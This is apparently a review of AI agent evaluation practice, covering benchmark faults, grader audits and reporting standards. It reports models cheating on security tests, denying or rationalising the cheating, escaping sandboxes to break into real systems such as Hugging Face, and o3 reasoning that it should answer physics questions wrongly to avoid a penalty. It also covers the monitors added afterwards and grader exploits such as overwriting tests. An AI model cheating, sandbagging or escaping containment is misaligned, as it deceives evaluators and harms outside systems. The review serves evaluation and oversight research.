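AISI's figures look so different because its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts attempts to cheat in security tests, and failed attempts were much more common than successes. Every model it examined attempted to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI also reads transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of its published results.

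Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for checking the record. When AISI questioned models about their cheating, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Once evaluators find cheating, they have to decide how to count it. If an agent passes 50 of 100 runs but cheated in five of the passes, counting those five as failures gives 45%, while discarding them gives 45 out of 95, or 47%. CAISI accepts discarding such runs when cheating is rare and suggests automatically failing them when it is common. Evaluators should set the rule in the protocol beforehand, since the choice could reverse a close comparison.

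CAISI now runs coding evaluations offline and limits internet access in security evaluations to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also rewrote its rules, because CVE-Bench had forbidden agents to look up any additional information, even though CAISI considered downloading the target's source code legitimate. The clearer rules also reduced the scanner's false alarms.

Reading transcripts can also raise scores by exposing faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the airline tasks of τ-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, and found faulty instructions, data or grading in 25 of the 50 tasks. Without those tasks, agents' average chance of succeeding five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the average on the faulty tasks must have been about 1.6%. The researchers began with tasks that almost every agent failed, so they may have overlooked faults that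 made tasks too easy. Still, they later learned that another team had found many of the same problems.

The transcripts also showed that customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break company policy about four times as often as they persuaded Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the two models had roughly equal scores.

### Containing the test

A cheating agent can harm outsiders if it has hacking skills and a route to the internet. Evaluators therefore run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In 2026, agents affected real systems anyway, at two leading developers and a government institute.

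In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in a sandbox without direct internet access and, to measure their full ability, turned off safeguards that its public products use. The models escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented.

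OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already had software that monitored models' reasoning during much of its other work, but didn't run it on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident.

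Staff had also seen warnings. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised them that stopping the run was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report. The company now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also strengthening the isolation of its sandboxes.

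Checking the tasks might also have helped. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents rarely gave up, and these 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another through an unauthorised channel. OpenAI is now training models to stop safely when a task is broken.

AISI had a similar experience that month. In 10 of 122 runs of a security exercise, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had also misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its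 intended scope. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, and several models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Testing the connection before the run would probably have revealed the mistake. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. However, a search can't find incidents in transcripts it leaves out, and SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that this one had omitted a batch. A wider search found a fourth incident, dating from January.

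Anthropic then added a live check, which it describes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also scanned transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. It found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these incidents compromised outside systems. Evaluators could reduce the danger from such mistakes by cutting off live internet access during tests, though this would make some tests less realistic.

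### Evaluation awareness

Investigators of these incidents also had to ask whether the agents knew their targets were real. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make the model behave better than it would in ordinary use. It can also lower its score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should get physics questions wrong because it would be penalized for doing too well.

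Evaluators can measure models' stated awareness of being tested by using a scanner to count transcripts that mention a test or a role play. The Network asks evaluators to report such cases with the results. Transcripts may also show what revealed the test. Dubois and colleagues recount that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, displayed a folder path containing the word "benchmark", and that researchers noticed this only later.

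Comparing a model's behaviour with and without stated suspicion of a test gives some idea of how suspicion affects it. Anthropic found a "moderate effect" in Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test, according to Upstox. The comparison is imperfect because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

Changing the cues about whether the setting is real is a better experiment. Anthropic edited a transcript from one of its incidents to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. This is evidence against the idea that the model attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. The evidence is limited because the model may not have believed the edited setting was real either.

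Nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a model knows it is being tested when it doesn't say so. Suppose an evaluator reads 200 transcripts in which the model never mentions a test and never does anything harmful. A well-behaved model would produce such transcripts, but so would a model that silently recognises tests and behaves well only then. The evaluator could truthfully complete every item on a checklist and still not know which kind of model it was. A checklist can require evaluators to report which cues that might reveal a test they changed, and how the model's behaviour differed, but the report will cover only the cues they thought to change.

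## Checklists for agent benchmarks and the errors they found

In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which developers can use to look for faults in a benchmark before anyone uses it to score agents. Reading transcripts, by contrast, reveals faults only after someone has run the evaluation. Zhu and colleagues also applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks and measured how much some of the faults could change the scores, which few checklist designers have done.

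### Building the checklist

Zhu and colleagues selected 17 agent benchmarks to study. They drew them from model announcements and technical reports that eight AI companies published between January 2024 and March 2025, and from benchmarks that had won conference awards. They combined what they learned with published bug reports, advice on software testing and their own experience building benchmarks.

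Many checklist items come from specific mistakes in benchmarks. For example, KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, left the correct results in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them. One item for developers is therefore to clear everything left over from earlier runs.

The checklist has 43 items in three parts. Ten items cover task validity, or whether a task tests the intended ability. Developers should keep the agent away from the answers and freeze the environment at release so that no task depends on a live website. They should also look for odd results in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

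Twenty items cover outcome validity, which is whether the grader correctly judges success. The items that apply depend on the type of grader. If it searches the reply for a key phrase, it must not pass an agent that lists every possible answer. If it compares a database with an expected final state, that state must be complex enough that an agent can't reach it by a trivial change. If the grader is a language model, developers need evidence that its judgments match people's.

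The last 13 items cover reporting, which matters most when developers can't remove a fault. For example, they should publish the score of an agent that does nothing and estimate how much known faults affect the results.

Zhu and colleagues wrote an example report for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. In a sample of BIRD's reference answers, 11.65% were wrong. They correct the published score *p* with the formula *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*, where *e* is the share of wrong reference answers. This lowers the leading system's score from 74.9% to about 69%.

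A faulty key will usually fail a correct answer, but it passes an incorrect one only if that answer matches the key's mistake. The formula ignores this difference and treats a pass and a fail as equally likely to be undeserved. The leading system's true score is therefore more likely to be above 74.9%. If it failed every question with a faulty key, it got about 85% of the sound ones right (74.9/0.8835). A developer who copied the model report would satisfy the checklist item but would probably mislead readers about the direction of the error.

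### The audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues gave each benchmark one point for every applicable item it satisfied. Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one item on task validity, seven on outcome validity, and all ten on reporting. Eight had design weaknesses that their developers didn't acknowledge.

These counts give trivial and severe faults the same weight. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, failed on task validity only because its prompt didn't state the versions of tools such as Python. SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, failed because an agent could overwrite the tests.

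The ratings aren't entirely consistent either, so the measured errors are better evidence than the totals. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites, failed the item on implementation flaws because an agent that does nothing passes 4.4% of its tasks. The customer-service benchmark τ-Bench passed that item despite having the same weakness on a much larger scale.

### An agent that does nothing

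The airline part of τ-Bench has 50 tasks. In 19 of them (38%), the customer wants something the airline's rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the rules and refuses. The grader then compares the database with the expected one. Because the correct outcome is no change, an agent that returns an empty reply also passes.

A developer who checked each task against the item on trivial changes should notice the problem with these 19, because "unchanged" is the simplest possible expected state. Following the reporting item would reveal it even faster, because an agent that does nothing would score 38%.

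An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%, less than the 38% scored by the agent that did nothing. It must have failed some of the 19 tasks, presumably by making changes that the rules forbade. These tasks therefore test something, but the grader can't distinguish a correct refusal from inaction. The 38 points are the error only for an agent that does nothing, so it would be wrong to subtract them from every model's score.

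An agent that passes 25 of the 50 tasks, including all 19 of these, has completed only 6 of the other 31, or 19%. A reader who sees a score of 50% can't tell whether the remaining passes reflect good judgement.

The problem gets worse when τ-Bench requires an agent to succeed several times in a row. This lowers most agents' scores, but an agent that does nothing behaves the same way every time and still scores 38%.

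### Other measured errors

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Tests varied the input values but not their shape or their layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests | Up to 100% with no job done |
| WebArena | The grader ignored irrelevant extra text, and a model used as a grader accepted empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
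| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites had changed since release | 28 points too low |

The KernelBench figure is the most informative because it comes from programs that an AI system actually wrote. Zhu and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in a sample of these programs and write extra tests. They checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all the programs.

Random testing can also fail when the inputs don't affect the output. One function, similar to those in KernelBench, subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If every test input is between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero. A program that ignores its input and returns zero would pass any number of these tests but be wrong for an input of 3.

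The SWE-Lancer figure is the most an agent could gain by cheating. It doesn't mean that any published score was wrong by that much.

The OSWorld figure is a maximum, and it applies only to the Chrome tasks. Changes to websites had broken 13 of those 46 tasks (28%), so an agent could lose 28 points only if it would otherwise have solved all 13. Across all 369 OSWorld tasks, those failures would lower the score by at most 3.5 points.

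Graders also misjudge individual answers, both accepting wrong ones and rejecting right ones. In one WebArena task, the agent has to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to the airport. The correct answer in the key is 63 minutes. One agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, a total of 53, and the grading model accepted it.

BIRD's grader can reject correct answers. One question is about the country with the smallest population. If two countries tie, a query could reasonably return one or both, but the grader accepts only the result that matches the key.

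### CVE-Bench before and after

CVE-Bench, the benchmark in which agents exploit security flaws, is the only one here with a measured effect from a repair. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise it and measured agents' success rates before and after.

For one type of attack, the grader checked a log for a certain command. The command could appear there without having run, so agents passed for attacks that hadn't worked. This error raised the measured success rate by 32.5 points and is the source of the paper's headline figure of 33. Agents could also connect directly to a server that only a successful attack should have reached. Blocking direct connections lowered success rates by 10 points.

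The case shows that the faults were real and large, and that fixing them changed the scores. It is much weaker evidence that the faults were found because of the checklist. There was only one benchmark and no control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have found in the same time without a checklist. Yuxuan Zhu was also the first author of both the checklist and CVE-Bench, and three of the checklist's items cite CVE-Bench.

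The item that Zhu and colleagues cite for the log fault only loosely matches it. The item requires the expected result to include every state that a successful agent could produce. Taken literally, this stops a grader from failing agents that succeeded, but this grader was passing attacks that had failed. The item may have prompted somebody to examine the grader, but recognising the fault required knowing how these attacks work. A team without that knowledge might have ticked the item and missed the fault.

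### Automated audits

Checking every task by hand takes experts a long time. In 2026, several groups had language models do much of the work.

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced BenchGuard in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* BenchGuard gives a model the instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings for one task and has it look for contradictions between them. They applied it to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that the benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed, and found 12 faults that the creators confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution used a different one. In another task, agents had to write drugs in a chemical notation, but the grader searched for their ordinary names.

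*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit, which uses an agent to collect a benchmark's files and inspect them with ordinary software tools. The agent reads only the task files in static mode, and also reads records of agents attempting the task in trajectory mode. It judges whether most of five competent developers could write a solution that passes the tests using only the instructions. It rates an issue as major if expertise can't make up for missing information, or if the tests don't fit the task.

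In static mode, it flagged major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

#### Cost and accuracy

| | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per task | About $0.12 with the best single model, $0.29 with five models | About $0.60 |
| Known faults found | 13 of 24 with the best single model, 20 of 24 with five | 14 of 21 |
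| Flags that proved right | 39% exactly matched an expert's correction | 73% of 56 major flags |

People working independently of the auditing tools identified the known faults. Experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks in BixBench, a biology benchmark, and the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had proposed repairs. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on the BixBench tasks with the same model that BenchGuard used. Their tool found 15 of the 24 known faults and BenchGuard found 13, a difference too small to show that either tool is better.

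BenchGuard's 39% precision is for the best single model and is an underestimate, because the experts may not have found every fault. For example, all five models flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples, a fault the experts hadn't recorded. Of the five models' 272 findings that didn't match the experts', only 24 looked like strong candidates for real faults, and those covered five distinct problems. Sorting the findings took people less than an hour.

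The 73% precision for Auto Benchmark Audit comes from the team's own manual review, and rises to 91% if partly correct flags count. With only 56 flags, the 95% interval for the 73% is about 60% to 83%. If the same precision held for every benchmark, the share of tasks with major issues would be about 19% rather than 25.7%, not counting any the tool missed.

#### What reading the files misses

When Wang and colleagues audited benchmarks in both static and trajectory mode, static mode found only about half of the major issues that trajectory mode found. Some faults, such as a missing resource or a change in the environment, show up only when an agent runs.

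In SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, static mode flagged 57 of the 500 tasks, 21 of them as major. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 faulty tasks, so the tool missed at least 25 of those even if all its flags were right. OpenAI may have counted milder faults, but the gap is too large to assume that an unflagged task is sound.

BenchGuard has trouble with subject-specific conventions. No model detected the ambiguous definition of a ratio in one biology question. Tu and colleagues leave several types of agent benchmark to later work, including those that test web browsing and interactive tool use.

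### Running wrong solutions on purpose

A more direct way to test a grader is to give it solutions already known to be right or wrong. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for six benchmarks. They mainly studied software that writes graders automatically, and they needed to know which existing graders they could trust as a standard.

They started with a benchmark's reference solution, which should pass, and an agent that does nothing, which should fail. They then introduced small errors into the reference solution, for example by removing a step or changing a number, and checked whether the grader detected the errors. Where possible, they also made harmless changes that the grader should have accepted.

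| Benchmark | Tasks with a defect | How the researchers tested the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 27 of 82 | Solutions written to expose suspected flaws in the grader |
| DeepSWE | 36 of 106 | The reference code with one block of changes removed |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6 of 66 | Cut-down or corrupted versions of the reference result |

These rates aren't comparable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the researchers excluded half the tasks because the reference solutions didn't work in their environment. They found 6 defective tasks among 33, or 18%.

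The figure for defective tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, is probably too low. A language model read the graders' code and flagged 723 suspected flaws, of which 158 survived a second model's attempt to refute them. The researchers tested 70 of the 158 by running a solution. They confirmed 36, refuted 2 and couldn't settle most of the others, because the reference solution didn't get full marks. Counting the untested flaws as well would make 62 of the 82 tasks defective.

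The figure for DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, may be too high because Zhang and colleagues treat any code with a block removed as incomplete, even though the block may have been unnecessary. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, 44 damaged solutions passed the tests, but 34 of them still met every requirement.

Some confirmed faults are hard to dispute. In Agents' Last Exam, one grader checks only five totals, so it gives full marks even when an agent assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Another passes a medical analysis that uses random numbers in place of the patients' survival times.

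A model used as a grader can also give inconsistent verdicts and reject correct answers. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, one model grades all 500 tasks. When it graded identical answers twice at temperature zero, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

This method gives firmer evidence than a flag from a model that has only read the files. Its main drawback is the work of getting each reference solution to run and judging doubtful cases by hand. It also misses many problems, because passing shows only that the grader rejects the wrong solutions someone thought to try. It rarely reveals unclear instructions, because whoever wrote the reference solution already knew what the instructions meant.

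### Why new benchmarks still contain faults

Developers have repaired or replaced several of the benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues examined, but some problems remain. The March 2026 release of τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-Bench, listed task quality among its changes. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that does nothing still earns full marks on 23 of its airline tasks, compared with 19 in the original. Wang and colleagues' tool flagged major issues in 60 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. The errors in KernelBench and SWE-Lancer are from the 2025 versions, and later versions may differ.

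Agents' Last Exam, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 appeared in 2026, after the checklist. The audits don't establish whether the developers used the checklist, so the faults in these benchmarks don't prove that it fails. But the τ²-Bench result shows that publishing a fault, along with a checklist item that catches it, isn't enough to get the fault fixed.

A benchmark can also pass the checklist and still be faulty. In Zhu and colleagues' audit, SWE-bench Verified passed all ten items on task validity, with the comment that its evaluation process "is secure". Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which an exploit that solved no tasks scored 100% on that benchmark, as well as on SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could alter, and relied on the output. Zhu and colleagues had a checklist item for this kind of fault and had found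 a similar one in SWE-Lancer, but missed this one.

Tu and colleagues suggest that such oversights happen because people who have built a solution find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, so they leave out details that seem obvious to them. A checklist can't help much if the same person answers it, because the instructions will still seem clear to them. A model or an outsider who sees only the files can notice missing details more easily, even with less expertise.

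Developers also have to avoid both rejecting valid solutions and accepting incomplete ones. When OpenAI had people screen SWE-bench problems in 2024, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. More flexible graders can reduce this error, and DeepSWE's developers wrote theirs to accept any working solution, but a more flexible grader can also accept incomplete work. In Agents' Last Exam, 91 of the 158 surviving flaws made graders too lenient and 29 made them too strict.

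Having a model write the graders doesn't yet solve this problem. The graders that Veritas generated for Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

The amount of grading code is also a problem. The graders for the 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam run to about 43,000 lines, more than 500 per task. A checklist item such as "addresses potential edge cases" gives a developer a goal, but doesn't identify which of those lines is wrong. Running an agent that does nothing and a few damaged solutions through every grader would be more useful, because it can reveal faults the developer didn't suspect. These tests would also be easy to repeat after each change to the benchmark, whereas a checklist completed at release can't account for a website that changes a year later.

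## Reporting standards and what developers disclose

Outsiders can question an answer key or try wrong solutions on a grader only if the developer has published enough about the test. Disclosure under a reporting standard could reduce errors because readers may find faults and get them corrected, and authors who expect readers to check may take more care.

Both effects depend on someone reading. If each competent reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a particular mistake, the chance that at least one of 20 readers notices it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). Authors may take care for a while because they wrongly believe that people check, but that is unlikely to last.

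Most leading AI developers disclose their evaluations in a model card, also called a system card or model report, published with a new model. The format dates from 2019. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) argues that it suits today's models poorly because the original template doesn't link each ability to a benchmark, prompt and metric, and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Developers therefore decide for themselves what to include, and some publish no card. *Position* (2026) audited 14 widely used image and video generators for information on child safety and found no public card for several of them, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine.

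### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how model reports describe benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It does not fully cover red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, or studies that compare people working with and without AI.

All the information has to be in the model report. If a benchmark's original paper gives human experts' scores but the developer's report doesn't repeat them, the developer gets no credit. Developers therefore have to repeat some information, but readers have only one document to search.

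The standard grew out of an earlier checklist by one of the authors. Three of them expanded it separately, merged their drafts and asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people also used a near-final version to score two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response. As with REFORMS, this process shows that experts found the criteria sensible, but it doesn't show that following them reduces mistakes.

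| Group | Criteria | Example of what the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would show that the model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Who wrote the answer key, and whether anyone checked it |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | Confidence intervals and the number of runs |
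| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores, or the reason for not having any |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | How long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives. For example, three apply to human graders and another three to a model used as a grader.

A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 for each it partly satisfies and 0 for the rest. A half point requires all the information that STREAM lists as the minimum for that criterion, and a full point also requires all or most of a second list. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a 95% confidence interval, and the second list includes the number of runs. A report that gives only the interval therefore earns half a point, while one that gives only the number of runs earns none. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent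 scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

STREAM awards points for including information, even if it is easy to misread. In its own example of good reporting, an invented model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Variation between runs accounts for nearly all of that interval, since 1.96 × 8.2/√10 is 5.1 points either way. The example would still earn full marks, although the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

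Other criteria may work mainly by making authors careful. For example, a company that would have to report giving staff only two days to consider the results might give them two weeks instead, even though knowing how long they had wouldn't help a reader find a faulty answer key.

### Details too dangerous to publish

A full description of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could help someone build a weapon. STREAM therefore lets developers omit hazardous details without losing points if they share them with an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the model report. For instance, the institute might confirm that the developer's elicitation followed good practice.

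Under this arrangement, the institute is the only reader of files that many people might otherwise have read. The statement has little value unless the institute had the time and expertise to look for faults in them.

Running a separate test gives stronger evidence than reading the developer's account. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation where two of STREAM's authors work, tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Its published summary gives the dates of access (2 to 9 April), discloses that a filter for biological content was off, and reports that the model beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge.

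SecureBio also withholds information. For most of its private tasks, it doesn't give developers the solutions, and it reports only summary statistics so that they can't optimise for particular tasks. This protects the test, but it also prevents developers from finding mistakes in the answer key.

Developers may also disagree with STREAM about what is safe to publish. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* sorts information about biological evaluations into three tiers: key findings and public benchmark results can be shared with everyone, in-depth methods can be shared with trusted networks, and private datasets and specific vulnerabilities stay private. STREAM calls for publishing much of the second tier, including example prompts and the tools available to the model.

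### Three model reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available.

| Model report | Criteria at least partly met | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | Human scores on a virology test; a clear note that OpenAI had made another test open-ended | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test |
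| Anthropic's Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test | Human scores on the virology test; thresholds for individual benchmarks | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test | Human scores |

Of the 23 criteria in the tally, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. No report included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a description of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

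The virology test shows how an omission can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI named the format in its report but didn't warn that the easier version might not distinguish the two models. SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI could not have cited it.

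Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the six results in Google's Gemini report. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original report showed only that it beat earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues disclose, however, that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which makes that comparison flawed.

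All three researchers helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score the reports differently. They discussed each judgement as a group and invited the companies to object. The three reports came out before STREAM, so the results can't show whether the standard has changed what developers disclose.

Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for 2026 model reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is more recent, but it grades companies' safety practices overall. It credits Anthropic with strong elicitation and OpenAI with strong external testing, judging the work as well as the reporting.

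In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored the overall openness of 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 41, down from 58 a year earlier, though the two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had changed many of the indicators and added companies. They found that companies tended to publish evaluation results but gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't rule out contamination.

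### Evaluation Cards

STREAM examines one report closely. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that collects results from many sources and marks what is missing. To decide what to look for, they took 730 recommendations from 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who run or use evaluations.

Software assembles each card from public databases, so developers don't have to fill in a form, and it links every score to the exact test behind it. For example, "GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced section of a benchmark called MATH-500, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Readers such as policymakers can use a plain-language view.

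In June 2026 the system held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checks four things.

| Check | What the software looks for | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature and maximum answer length, plus further details for agents | At least one is missing from 96.5% of 50,461 distinct results |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about the benchmark and its reporting have an entry | The median benchmark has 10.7% |
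| Provenance | Who reported the score | Only one party reported 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Scores from different organisations that differ by more than 5% of the scale | 94 of 181 groups (51.9%) |

The system gives no grades or pass marks, partly because developers might present a complete card as proof of a good evaluation.

#### How the records can exaggerate the gaps

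The scores come from Every Eval Ever, a public database that volunteers help to fill. It takes in results from papers, leaderboards and the logs of evaluation software (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*). It accepts partial records because a strict standard would exclude many existing results. Contributors who don't know a setting can leave it out or enter what they do know in a free-form field.

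An evaluator may have disclosed a setting even if its field in a record is empty. The temperature, for example, might be in the appendix of a paper from which someone copied only the table of scores. One sample record in Reuel and colleagues' paper comes from the summary file of HELM, a well-known public test suite. The record contains scores but no temperature or answer length, and it lists the software version as "unknown", although HELM's logs may well contain all three.

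The figures for developers' own reports look especially doubtful. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' records contained an average of 0.0% of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for outsiders' records. But Reed and colleagues found that many model reports do give some basic information about elicitation, which suggests that some of the information was lost when the reports were added to the database.

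The median completeness of 10.7%, or three fields out of 28, mostly reflects missing benchmark cards. Many of the fields come from these separate cards, which a language model drafts from published material, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with cards averaged 93% and those without averaged 11%. A benchmark without a card could score this low even if it had a thorough 40-page paper.

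Matching names is another source of error. In samples of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software correctly identified 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. If it splits one benchmark into two, two organisations' reports look like single reports, which inflates the 98.2%. If it merges two benchmarks, their scores seem to conflict. The paper gives an example of conflicting scores on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, where "Llama 3.2" has both 20.9% and 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so both scores could be correct but belong to different models.

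The 51.9% covers only the 181 groups in which organisations had reported the same metric. Of the about 900 model-benchmark pairs that several parties had reported, 7.2% contained a conflict. Results on small tests can also cross the 5% threshold easily, since two changed answers on a 30-question test move the score by 6.7 points.

Some large differences between scores are real. Batzner and colleagues cite LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark because two programs ran the test differently. The reproducibility check is also lenient in one respect, because temperature and answer length alone aren't enough to repeat a test. Some of the 3.5% of results that pass are therefore probably not reproducible either.

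The survey shows only that someone using these public records could rerun almost none of the scores without going back to the original source, and could rarely compare a score with a second one. This is a narrower conclusion than the headline figures suggest, because it is still unknown how often the original source also lacks the information. Researchers could find out by checking the original sources for a few hundred randomly chosen records.

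### EvalCards and the Canadian guidance

EvalCards is a separate proposal with a similar name. Each card briefly summarizes one model's evaluations. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and sorted the complaints into three kinds: results that nobody can reproduce, results that are hard to find or understand, and results that nobody can challenge. Their card lists the languages tested and, for each ability, the benchmark, metric and prompting method. It also lists any safety evaluations and any outside risk assessments.

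The cards are based on existing documentation. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, lists 11 benchmark results, six of them without a metric. It has no information on safety tests or outside assessments. The gaps are easy to see, but the card marks them all "N.A", so a reader can't tell whether Alibaba ran no safety tests or ran some without reporting them.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that all evaluators disclose at least the evaluation's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous material, methods for defeating safeguards and a large share of test items. How much they share should depend on whether the reader is the public, a trusted body such as a government institute, or the developer.

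| | STREAM | EvalCards | Evaluation Cards | Canadian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chemical and biological benchmarks in one report | All of one model's evaluations | Many models and sources | Any evaluation |
| Who supplies the information | The developer | The developer | Software, from public records | The evaluator |
| Scoring | 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion | None | Flags and share of fields filled | None |

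The Canadian guidance asks evaluators to declare their relationship with the developer, which helps readers decide how sceptical to be. It also warns against ranking models whose confidence intervals overlap, but a paired comparison can still show a real difference between such models. Readers would need the results for each question to make that comparison. The minimum list doesn't mention these results, though Every Eval Ever can store them.

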